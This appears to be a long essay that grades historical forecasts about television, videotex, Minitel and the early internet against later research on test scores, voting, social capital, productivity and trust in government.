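In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied the scores of more than 300,000 pupils who took tests in 1965. They compared older and younger pupils in the same city, who had grown up with different amounts of television before they started school. They estimated that each extra preschool year with television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on an IQ scale. That could easily be chance, but the data rule out harm of more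 than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school.

In a 1982 study, Karen Hennigan and her colleagues had used the same licensing freeze to examine crime. Violent crime did not rise when a city got television, but larceny did. They suggested that poorer viewers may have resented the comfortable lives they saw on the screen. The result counts against the idea that television quickly made American cities more violent. It cannot settle the argument about violent programmes, because it covers only the first few years, when children who had grown up with television were too young to commit many crimes.

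### Voters

Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, the president's son and then governor general of the Philippines, gave Dunlap the most confident political forecast. He predicted that voters would see and hear their leaders, take a lively interest in policy, act more intelligently, and follow local party machines less. His forecast was reasonable, because news by telegraph had raised turnout ninety years earlier.

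Gentzkow found that television instead lowered voter turnout. *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) compares American counties that got television at different times because of the Second World War and the freeze on new station licenses. In midterm elections, turnout fell by about two percentage points for each decade that a county had television, which would account for about half of the national decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The effect in presidential years was smaller and uncertain. When television arrived, newspaper reading and radio listening dropped sharply, and people knew less about politics. The early networks covered presidents but hardly mentioned congressional races, so viewers who gave up their newspaper for television lost most of their news about those races.

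One of Sarnoff's narrower predictions was more accurate. In July 1939 he wrote that a candidate's good appearance might become more important because voters would see candidates in close-up. *Looking the Part* (2011), by Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson, found that good-looking candidates gained most among voters who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. This is firmer evidence than the usual story that people who heard the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate on the radio thought Nixon had won, because that story rests on one small survey.

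Other forecasters worried about propaganda. In 1937 Ogburn directed a federal report on future inventions, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* lists television among the thirteen inventions that the report singled out. According to a syndicated newspaper account, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, the report expected television to put theatres in millions of homes, radically change schooling, and offer even greater possibilities for propaganda "on a none too critical human race".

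Evidence from Italy suggests that television can change votes without propaganda. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's private network, later called Mediaset, reached some towns several years before others, largely because of where he could buy transmitters. It showed films, cartoons, soap operas and game shows, and had no national news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, 2019) compared towns with early and late access. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's share of the vote was about one percentage point higher in towns the network had reached early, and the gap lasted for five elections.

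The effect was strongest among people who were children when the channels arrived and among the elderly. For older voters, the most likely explanation is that they stayed loyal to the channels and later watched their slanted news. The younger group did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and took less interest in civic life, which may have made simple populist language more appealing to them.

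This is hard to reconcile with the American test scores unless television's effect depended on the programmes and what they replaced. Italian children already had a public broadcaster with strong educational aims, whereas some American children in 1950 heard very little English at home. Bogart was right that television works through what people want from it, but its effects also depend so much on who chooses the programmes that "neutral" is the wrong word for it.

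### Neighbours and strangers

The essayist E. B. White saw television in 1938 and wrote about it in *One man's meat*, a column dated July and published in the October issue of Harper's (White, 1938). In its famous sentence, he called television "the test of the modern world" and predicted either an unbearable disturbance of the peace or "a saving radiance in the sky", a forecast that could not fail because it allowed for both. He also thought, more specifically, that people would spend more hours of each day on distant, concocted sights and would forget "the primary and the near". The Frailest Thing's *E.B. White, Prophetic Media Critic* reproduces the passage.

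Benjamin Olken tested something close to this in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009). In the mountains of Java, ridges limit how many channels a village can receive. Across more than 600 villages, each extra channel went with more time watching and listening, about 7% fewer local social groups, and about 11% fewer group meetings attended by the typical adult. People also said they trusted one another less. These findings fit White's expectations, but village government, more surprisingly, seemed to suffer no harm. In villages with better reception, people discussed a local road project at meetings no less than elsewhere, and no more money went missing from it.

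Seeing life elsewhere on television may have done some good for women in rural India. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of them got cable television in that time. *The Power of TV* (2009) reports that after cable arrived, women in those villages were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, less likely to prefer sons, and more likely to have a say in household decisions. They also had fewer pregnancies. The most popular programmes were soap operas about educated city families. Twenty-one villages is a small number. Some women may also have learned from television what to tell an interviewer without changing their minds, though that would not easily explain the fall in pregnancies.

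The forecasters with the highest hopes for contact with strangers expected television to improve relations between nations. Dunlap predicted that suspicions between peoples "will be obliterated". In *Here Is Television* (1946), the producer Thomas Hutchinson thought television should do more for peace than any other material force. People had already said the same of the telegraph cable, the wireless and the telephone, and they were wrong about television too.

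Major General James Harbord, the chairman of RCA, made a far better forecast about war. He told Dunlap it was within the realm of "bad dreams or a delirium" that men watching a television screen might steer unmanned aircraft full of explosives to targets in enemy territory. He expected this to take twenty years, but the US Navy did it in the Solomon Islands in 1944. Harbord also expected television to affect civilians' morale, and many people believe it did during the Vietnam War. But the political scientist John Mueller found that as casualties rose, public support for that war fell in much the same way as it had for the Korean War, when few homes had television sets.

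### Scores and missed effects

The second column counts back from 1954, the year in which most American homes had television.

| Claim | Years ahead | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home theatre will be most people's chief recreation (Gilfillan, 1912) | 42 | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| Theatres, cinemas and orchestras will almost all go (Gilfillan, 1912) | 42 | Derivative | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
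| Cinemas have nothing to fear (Sarnoff, 1931) | 23 | Derivative | Not borne out | Underestimate |
| Attending college may become obsolete (Cutten, 1932) | 22 | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Voters will act more intelligently (Roosevelt, 1932) | 22 | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Television will guide unmanned weapons (Harbord, 1932) | 22 | Direct | Borne out | About right |
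| More possibilities for propaganda (federal report, 1937) | 17 | Derivative | Undecidable | – |
| The remote will displace the near (White, 1938) | 16 | Derivative | Partly borne out | About right |
| The average family has no time for it (New York Times, 1939) | 15 | Direct | Not borne out | Underestimate |
| Candidates' looks will matter more (Sarnoff, 1939) | 15 | Derivative | Borne out | About right |
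| A great force for peace (Hutchinson, 1946) | 8 | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Everyone will come under common influences (Siepmann, 1950) | 4 | Derivative | Borne out for about thirty years | About right |
| Violent programmes will breed violent crime (common fear, 1950s) | – | Derivative | Not borne out in the early years; undecidable later | – |

Forecasts made closer to television's arrival were not much more accurate. Gilfillan, who had no working television to study, judged its place in family life better than the showmen of 1939 did only weeks before a regular service began.

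The fall in midterm turnout is the clearest effect that forecasters missed. Gilfillan expected people to read fewer novels, and Barton considered whether television would displace newspapers, but no known forecaster suggested that people who read less might also vote less. Critics of game shows and cartoons worried about taste and morals, but nobody warned that these programmes might help the owner of the channels that showed them to become prime minister.

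Nobody foresaw the change in Indian wives' position either. Gilfillan came closest when he wrote that the home theatre would be "a minister of life" in small towns and the country, but he was thinking of symphonies and lectures on Herculaneum.

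## What did planners foresee of computer networks before the web?

Brecht had complained that radio listeners could not answer back, and neither could television viewers. Computer networks carried messages in both directions. In the 1960s engineers began connecting distant keyboards to shared computers, and in 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency started linking the computers themselves through the Arpanet. Outside France, few people had used a network before the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, so most forecasters had to guess what the public would do with one.

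### Communities of interest

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each directed computing research for the Defense Department, based their predictions on a working system. Their essay *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) describes a meeting organised by Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. About twenty people sat around six screens, moved a pointer with mice, and called up files from a computer as they spoke. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did a week's work in two days. Everyone was in one room, but the two men argued that the participants could have been thousands of miles apart.

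They also worked out what using a network would cost. A link between Boston and Washington came to $16 an hour, the same as flying down for the day if a traveller's time was worth $16 an hour. The cost of processing had been halving every two years, so its $5 share of the hourly total would fall below 65 cents in six years. They therefore gave 1974 as the earliest date for networks of a useful size, provided everyone joined in. That date was too early, as the Arpanet still had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, according to the Pew Research Center.

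Licklider and Taylor were much better at predicting how people would use a network. They expected communities "not of common location, but of common interest", connected by a "network of networks". Each user would have a program called OLIVER that kept track of their friends and purchases and handled minor business for them. They warned that if only a favoured few could get online, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They also wrote, probably at least half as a joke, that unemployment would disappear because the whole world would be busy debugging software.

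Their forecast that people would seldom make a purely business trip was serious but wrong, as business travel kept growing for decades. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, explains part of the mistake. Planners of video conferencing counted the trips it might replace, but much of its value came from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without key people, or not at all.

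### Fifty years ahead

Also in 1968, the Foreign Policy Association published *Toward the Year 2018*, a volume of essays in which experts looked fifty years ahead. The historian Jill Lepore reviewed it for the New Yorker at the end of 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her review at length.

J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, expected people to send pictures and text and operate distant computers, eventually on a scale approaching the telephone's. He was right, but he admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who later collected early telephone forecasts, made a more specific prediction. He expected tax, medical, school, bank and job records to be stored on connected computers, and thought a researcher in 2018 would be able to tabulate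 what people with low IQs and an unemployed relative bought in shops. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer.

The technical part of this forecast came true. The answer to the legal question depends on the type of record and the country. American laws passed in 1974 restrict access to school and federal records, but American companies freely trade data about purchases. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the year Pool had been asked about.

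Lepore concluded that most of the expected machines had arrived but that their consequences were "wildly different from those anticipated". She blamed experts who left the consequences for others to sort out, and told WSHU (2018) that she would have asked historians, literature professors and activists instead. Her criticism fairly applies to Pool's silence on policy, but he was a social scientist, and his essay stands up very well as a forecast. Other contributors did worse: according to NPR's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), the volume was right about pocket computers and video calls but wrong about control of the climate and a universal language, which Carty had also promised.

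### Thirty services and an imaginary newspaper

In 1970 Paul Baran, an engineer whose ideas had helped make the Arpanet possible, worked with A. J. Lipinski to survey a panel of experts for the Institute for the Future, a research organisation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer written questions anonymously, see the group's combined answers, then answer again in the hope of reaching a consensus. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) puts the survey's cost at about $250,000 and names AT&T as the sponsor.

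The panel considered thirty services for the home, including banking, shopping from store catalogues, restaurant reservations, films on demand, paid work at home, and a "dedicated newspaper" whose contents the reader chose in advance. All thirty now exist in some form, but the predicted timing was poor. Baran's summary, *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), predicted that the industry would start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. By the time it appeared, he had to add a second article explaining why nothing had happened yet. American consumer services of this kind took in about $115 million in 1987.

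The institute's later tribute to Baran, *Forecasting the Internet*, calls his forecasts of online shopping, news and banking amazing but omits the dates and the market estimate, a mild case of survivorship bias. Elton criticises the Delphi method because people who choose to become experts in a new service may have an interest in its rapid growth. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the public will want the service.

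Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff relied partly on scenarios in *The Network Nation*, first published in 1978, which includes pages from an imaginary newspaper, the Boswash Times, dated between 1981 and 1994. They had studied computerised conferencing, in which group members write to one another through terminals and read the messages when it suits them. According to *The Network Nation Revisited*, a later thesis, they predicted that most organisations would make prominent use of conferencing by the mid-1980s and that it would be as widespread as the telephone by the mid-1990s. They also expected it to significantly reduce television viewing at home.

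Both dates were too early, partly because offices took to the fax machine first. In the late 1970s technical experts had expected electronic mail to beat fax easily, because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. But Elton points out that office workers cared more about compatible machines and easy training than about how much data they sent.

### Videotex

Around 1980, many planners expected videotex to bring such services to the public. A household would use a telephone line or cable to request pages of text and simple graphics from a central computer, and read them on a television set or a cheap terminal. Teletext was a one-way version that broadcast the pages.

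The British Post Office opened the first public videotex service, Prestel, in 1979. Crowther (1979), an engineer at the components manufacturer Mullard, wrote that the British systems were aimed at a significant new market in the home. Prestel never had many more than 90,000 subscribers, and a large share of them were businesses. Its customers also wanted different things from what its planners had imagined. Hough and Associates reported in May 1979 that games were earning the most and encyclopaedic information far less.

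The fullest American forecast came from John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and three colleagues at the Institute for the Future, who published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* in 1982. They combined market estimates with a scenario of an American home in 1998. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reports that their best estimate was that close to 40% of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s. She says they expected the pace of adoption to depend mostly on whether advertisers used the medium, since advertising would reduce the cost to users.

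*Tales from the trial trail* (1983) counted about three dozen American videotex experiments and services under way or in preparation, and described the industry as in "lively growth". Two newspaper groups ran the best-known services, Viewtron in Florida and Gateway in California. According to Library Technology Guides, Viewtron charged $39.95 a month and Gateway charged $29.95 plus $99 for a decoder, while a television monitor good enough for all of Gateway's features cost at least $600. Both services closed in 1986.

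| Forecast of adoption | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of useful size by 1974 at the earliest (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) | Fewer than 300 Arpanet computers in 1982 | Too soon |
| Sending text and pictures nearly as universal as the telephone, eventually (Pierce, 1968) | About nine in ten American adults online by 2018 | About right |
| Prominent in most organisations by the mid-1980s (Hiltz and Turoff, 1978) | Mid-1990s | Too soon by about 10 years |
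| As widely used as the telephone by the mid-1990s (Hiltz and Turoff, 1978) | About one in seven American adults online in 1995 | Too soon by over 20 years |
| 4 to 25 million American videotex households by 1990 (several companies, early 1980s) | About 1 million | Too soon |
| Two-way cable in 10 million homes by 1990 (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Cable internet reached 10 million homes in about 2002 | Too soon by about 12 years |
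| Home information services fairly widespread by 1998 (Institute for the Future, 1982) | A quarter of Americans online, but not through videotex | About right |

John Carey gives the range of 4 to 25 million in *The Market for New Residential Services* (1991). Even the lowest forecast was four times too high. The two-way cable figure comes from Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982), which gives a starting point of 60,000 homes in 1981.

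People disagreed about why Americans had not taken up videotex. NTIA (1988), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, blamed regulation, above all a court order that stopped the local Bell telephone companies from offering information services. It warned that ordinary Americans were becoming second-class citizens of the information age, behind large firms, computer owners and the French. But Prestel failed to attract households even with the backing of a national telephone monopoly, so regulation can't be the main explanation. Pew blames slow speeds and the lack of common standards.

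The services also did not match what people wanted. Carey found that the trials of the 1980s supplied vast amounts of information, whereas people wanted to communicate, be entertained, look up brief facts such as sports scores, and get tasks done. CompuServe, the largest American consumer service, had about 400,000 subscribers in early 1988, nearly all of them with computers at home. Its customers' connection time had quadrupled in five years. On a competing service, GEnie, the most popular feature was a bulletin board for owners of Apple Macintosh computers. But 94% of CompuServe's users were men, and their average household income was $56,000, so these services were still far from reaching a mass market.

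### Why France was different

Nobody would buy a terminal with nothing to read on it, and no company would supply services before people had terminals. The French telephone authority solved this problem with its telephone directory. Mayer (1988), in *The Growth of the French Videotex System and Its Implications for Consumers*, explains that the number of telephone lines in France had more than doubled between 1974 and 1979, which made printed directories obsolete almost at once and overwhelmed directory assistance. The authority therefore put the directory online and gave telephone subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for free. The scheme also provided orders for telephone manufacturers, who were running out of work.

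Paying for services was easy too. On the kiosk network, a user needed no subscription or password. Most services cost about 58 francs an hour, which the authority added to the telephone bill. It kept 22 francs and passed on the rest. In 1986 people spent more than 30 million hours connected to services other than the directory, and by mid-1987 there were about 2.9 million terminals. NTIA noted that the United States had fewer than half as many subscribers as France, despite having about five times as many telephone lines.

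The French planners also misjudged their users. Mayer reports that they had thought mainly of information retrieval and expected most services to charge subscriptions. The popularity of the anonymous, pay-as-you-go kiosk surprised them, as did some of its most popular services, in which users exchanged messages. These services were also very profitable, since the customers wrote the content.

Minitel shows that people would use a home network in the 1980s if someone paid for the equipment, but not that the investment was a good one. The state was spending 2 to 3 billion francs a year on it, more than it received, and most of the figures came from the telephone authority itself. Minitel lasted until 2012, but few other countries copied it successfully. Elsewhere, most of the uses planned for videotex arrived through personal computers and the web.

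### Scores and missed effects

| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities will form around shared interests (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| People will seldom make business trips (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) | Direct | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Linked records will expose private lives to researchers (Pool, 1968) | Derivative | Borne out technically, with legal limits | About right |
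| Homes will shop, bank and read news by network (Baran's panel, 1970) | Direct | Borne out, decades later | Overestimate for the 1980s |
| Conferencing will cut into television viewing (Hiltz and Turoff, 1978) | Direct | Borne out, decades later | About right |
| Much more work will be done at home by 1998 (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Direct | Partly borne out; large change only in 2020 | Overestimate for 1998 |
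| Households will get news on only the topics they like (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| Data about household behaviour will flow out of the home (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| Electronic referendums will settle routine questions (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Networks of voters might end the two-party system (Institute for the Future, 1982) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
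| Without the Bell companies, ordinary Americans will miss out (NTIA, 1988) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |

These planners foresaw online shopping, messaging, communities of interest and the loss of privacy. Consumer groups also foresaw real problems, though they had in mind a system other than the web. Mayer describes their worries in the early 1980s about advertisements posing as impartial advice, firms escaping national controls, and a growing gap between the information rich and the information poor.

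Many planners did not foresee how much of the material on networks ordinary users would write. Baran's thirty services include no games, and only a few would have let members of a household write to anyone. Most would have delivered something from a shop, school, bank or publisher. Newspaper owners also assumed that organizations like these would supply the material. French owners resisted videotex because they feared losing advertising, while American owners invested in it to defend themselves. Newspapers did lose much of their advertising after 2000, but to websites where the public posted its own notices.

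Videotex planners also expected a telephone, cable or newspaper company to decide what appeared on the network, but on the web anyone with a connected computer could publish a page without asking one. A court lifted the ban on the Bell companies' information services in 1991, but other firms, including America Online and many small local providers, brought millions of American households online over ordinary telephone lines. The public network grew out of the researchers' Arpanet, which Baran had helped to make possible, although in a 1982 study his own institute had expected households to connect through their television sets.

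## How well did the predictions of 1990 to 2011 about the internet turn out?

Predictions about the internet became plentiful once the public could use it. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, who teaches communications there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. Nobody seems to have assembled a collection this large for printing, the telegraph, radio or television.

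The team spent a month identifying 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s, then eight months looking for them in books, newspaper databases and search engines. It kept every prediction it found, whoever made it, drawing on nearly 500 publications. This is much better than a list of famously wrong predictions, but it isn't a fair sample of opinion. The team chose the 200 names about ten years later, which favours people who had become known for the internet by then, and anyone who thought the internet unimportant had little reason to write about it. Elon University also warns that people who wrote whole books of predictions, such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, are slightly over-represented, and that journalists may have altered some quotations. It does not grade the predictions, because in 2003 it was too early to judge most of them.

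Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, found that most commentators were favourable. She does not count hopes and fears, but Elon University summarises the balance of opinion on several topics. On balance, people expected the internet to increase trust and civic involvement. They also expected criminals to attack networks, users to copy whatever they liked, and governments and companies to monitor everyone. The fears proved more accurate than the hopes. The share of Americans who say they can trust most people fell from about 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, although the decline began long before the web. One reason may be that the fears mostly concerned direct effects, such as what a thief could do with a network, while the hopes were about society as a whole.

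Many people also predicted that familiar things would disappear. Anderson's list includes taxes, books, the CD, television, copyright law, big corporations, political parties, conventional schools, commuting and large cities. Thirty years later, only the CD has come close. Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired magazine, wrote in 1994 that copyright law in its existing form would be dead in 50 years, so that prediction could still come true.

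### Two famous sceptics

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek in February 1995. Poynter (2015) calls it "breathtakingly off target". In its best-known sentence, which Elon University reproduces, Stoll claimed that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM would replace a competent teacher, and no computer network would change how government works.

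Stoll was wrong about newspapers. American dailies sold about 58 million copies on a weekday in 1995 and roughly 21 million in 2022, including digital subscriptions. He was right about teachers. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) found that Dutch pupils made little or no progress when schools closed for eight weeks in 2020 and lessons moved online, even though few countries had better home internet connections. His claim about government is harder to grade, because people now file taxes and renew licences online, but parliaments and ministries still work much as they did.

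Stoll also scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet, but Amazon opened to the public that July. In a passage in Gizmodo's *The Internet?* that critics rarely quote, he complains of harassment and anonymous threats and adds, "When most everyone shouts, few listen." In a 2020 Pew survey, 41% of American adults said they had experienced harassment online. In Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, he doubts that working from home will replace offices. Even since the pandemic, Americans have worked only about a quarter of their paid days at home.

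Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting nearby computers, predicted in a December 1995 column that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova" and collapse in 1996, according to Elon University. He promised to eat the column if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he did so in front of about 1,000 people.

Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, explained that he had been looking for a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours of service. In the worst outage of 1996, at America Online (AOL), they lost 118 million. He seems to have calculated this by multiplying AOL's roughly six million subscribers by the 19 hours they were cut off. By the same arithmetic, users lost about 17 billion hours when Facebook's services failed for about six hours in October 2021, and the internet survived that too. Because Metcalfe had given a year for the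 collapse and later a way to measure it, it was easy to tell that his prediction was wrong.

Tait (2016) includes both men in *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet*, and also mocks Brian Carpenter for worrying in 1995 that information might stay online until it was five years out of date. Carpenter's worry proved correct.

### Would borders matter?

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) because he was angry about a new American law against indecency online. He told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Most of the text asserts rights, but it contains some predictions. Barlow wrote that governments had no means of enforcement that users had reason to fear. He also predicted that the "guard posts" that China, Russia, the United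 States and four other countries were putting up at the frontiers of cyberspace would soon stop working.

The indecency rules fell only because the US Supreme Court struck them down in 1997. China's guard posts have lasted. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools to get past the censors and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never activated the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Students read it regularly only after the researchers had encouraged them for a few months. They then kept reading, and their knowledge and opinions changed. Barlow had assumed that people behind a barrier would want to get through it. He said "we all get older and smarter" when he looked back on his optimism in 2004, as Crick (2017) reports in *21st anniversary of “A Declaration of the Independence of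 Cyberspace”*.

Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that digital technology could draw people into "greater world harmony". That passage, reproduced by Elon University, is too vague to grade. CNN reported a more precise prediction from him in November 1997, that in twenty years, children who were used to finding out about other countries with a mouse would not know what nationalism was. In November 2017, Britain was negotiating its departure from the European Union, and the American president had taken office promising "America first". Negroponte had already called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" in a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2013) summarised.

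### Distance and the economy

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, published *The Death of Distance* in 1997. Grossman (2019) recalls in *A short history of the future* that most people who wrote such books were enthusiasts who spent their time online, while Cairncross researched industries and business models. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper article evidently also from 1997, she compared the internet to the car in 1910. People could already see the car, she wrote, but it was much harder to foresee the suburb, the out-of-town superstore and the school run.

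She was right about direct effects. The price of a three-minute call from London to New York had fallen from £3.30 in 1986 to 63p when she wrote, and the internet later made such calls free. She expected work done with a keyboard and screen to move to places such as Barbados and Bangalore, and India's software and office-services industry now employs more than five million people. According to Laser Focus World's *The death of distance* (2001), the 2001 edition also predicted that people would need filters to cope with a deluge of information.

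Her greatest hope was for poor countries. She thought equal access to information would be "the most powerful force for economic development the world has ever seen". There is good evidence for a smaller effect. Mobile phone coverage reached different parts of the coast of Kerala, in India, at different times between 1997 and 2001. Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) shows that once fishermen had coverage, they began to ring round for the best price before landing their catch. They had been throwing away 5–8% of it for lack of buyers, and this waste almost stopped. Their profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less. The Atlantic cable had a very similar effect on the cotton trade. But the largest fall in poverty of the period took place in China, where factories and farm reform mattered far more than access to commodity prices.

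Layard's *The big picture* (1999) lists some of Cairncross's other predictions, including that inequality would fall between countries and rise within them. Both happened to a large extent, though again many other causes contributed. She also claimed that the fall in communication prices would be the most important force shaping society in the first half of the century (quoted in In Trust's *Death of distance*), which can't be judged until 2050.

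Cairncross told Grossman that the main things she had missed were the importance of physical proximity and the complexity of local supply chains. In 2019, three of the world's six most valuable companies were within 15 miles of one another in Silicon Valley. Cheap communication let a company sell to the whole world from one place, but skilled people still benefited from working near one another.

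The economist Paul Krugman, then at MIT, expected far less of the internet. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), he forecast that its growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. The quotation is genuine, and Snopes traced it to the technology magazine Red Herring after finding that it was not in a more playful piece Krugman had written for the New York Times in 1996.

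Krugman was reacting to the optimism of Herman Kahn, an earlier forecaster who had listed 100 innovations he thought very likely by 2000. Krugman found that only about a third had happened, but he also noticed that most of those were in information processing. The list was therefore a poor reason to doubt the internet.

Krugman's prediction about the internet's growth was wrong, as the number of users rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends his other prediction, that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, by nearly 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, and then by about 1.5% again until the pandemic. Computers and networks probably caused much of the boom, so by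 2005 their effect was larger than the fax machine's, but it did not last as long as enthusiasts had expected. Krugman later said he had been sceptical of a productivity boom "and I was wrong, OK?" (quoted in Econlib, 2014).

Productivity figures also leave out most of the value of free services. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the typical American would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Few respondents were offered real money, so the true figure could be much lower.

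In the same article, Krugman also predicted that productivity would drop and inflation would return. Econlib (2010) points out that neither happened. Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014) gives him some credit only for predicting a shortage of raw materials, which had nothing to do with the internet.

### What experts expected of 2020

Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center ran four surveys asking experts what effects the internet would have by 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) compared the answers with what happened and interviewed some of the experts. The verdicts below apply to the statements that the surveys gave the experts to read.

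| Statement about 2020 | Asked in | Experts' view | Verdict on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people smarter and better at making choices | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Not borne out |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Partly borne out |
| English has displaced some other languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Not borne out |
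| The internet has greatly advanced social tolerance | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Not borne out |
| Anyone, anywhere can get mobile communications very cheaply | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Partly borne out |
| Virtual reality makes most people more productive than the real world | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Not borne out |
| Skilled workers have happily merged work and personal time | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Partly borne out |
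| Most well-equipped users spend time each day in virtual or augmented worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not borne out |
| Technology firms in democracies must follow norms that protect citizens from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Not borne out |

The majority was clearly right only about the two statements it rejected. This is partly because most of the statements combined several claims, and one wrong claim was enough to make the whole statement wrong. The mobile statement, for example, also required perfect compatibility between networks worldwide. By 2020 about 93% of people lived within reach of a 3G signal or better, but in 2019 some 3.6 billion people did not use the internet. A gigabyte of mobile data cost 88 cents on average in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75 in Zimbabwe, where a currency crisis probably inflated the figure.

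The statement about institutions proved partly true because services moved online. But most Americans still doubted that their elected officials responded to them, and one of the experts, Stephen Downes, said he was surprised at how slowly organisations had changed.

Vogels and colleagues summarise the last statement as saying that technology firms would protect users from government interference. In the weaker original wording, such firms would be "expected to abide by a set of norms" and would face significant penalties in other markets if they helped an authoritarian government block or monitor protesters. Even this did not happen. In 2017 Apple removed apps for evading censorship from its Chinese store and went on selling phones everywhere else. Another 34% of the experts chose a darker scenario in which firms would earn significant income by censoring for autocrats. Vogels and colleagues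 judge that neither scenario came about.

The surveys asked experts whether they agreed with a statement, not how probable they thought it was, so "56% agreed" doesn't mean a 56% chance. Suppose that 56 of 100 experts think a statement 55% likely and the other 44 think it 5% likely. If each expert picks the more likely answer, 56% will agree, although the average probability they give it is only 33%. If all 100 think it 60% likely, all of them will agree. Without the experts' probabilities, nobody can check their calibration. The experts also volunteered, so they don't represent experts in general, and some may have voted for what they wanted. 'Gbenga Sesan, a Nigerian campaigner for digital rights who expected work and leisure to merge, later said he had been "speaking from a place of hope".

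The 2020 interviews are more revealing than the percentages. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future had argued in 2009 that the internet was making people better at solving new problems. In 2020 he said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. He and other futurists had thought of the internet as a way to get information, but people mainly used it to deal with one another. They had also assumed that it was good for marginalised groups to find each other, forgetting that some are marginal because they are harmful.

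Christine Boese, a digital strategist, correctly predicted more polarisation, but she thought it depended on the isolation of being online and did not expect it to spread to face-to-face life. She also pointed out that algorithmic feeds had not been a powerful force in 2007. Louis Nauges, who foresaw in 2005–06 that mobile access would dominate, admitted he had paid less attention to its effects on society. Several of these people were interviewed because they had been right, so their hindsight may be better than the other respondents'.

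### Politics and tolerance

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, provides the best evidence on trust in government. It combines maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for social media and video, with Gallup interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When a region went from no coverage to full coverage, the share of people with confidence in their government fell by about six percentage points compared with other regions of the same country.

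This may not be bad, because people with 3G were also more likely to notice real corruption. The effect disappeared where governments censored the internet, which is further evidence against Barlow. In Europe, both right-wing and left-wing populist parties gained votes where 3G spread.

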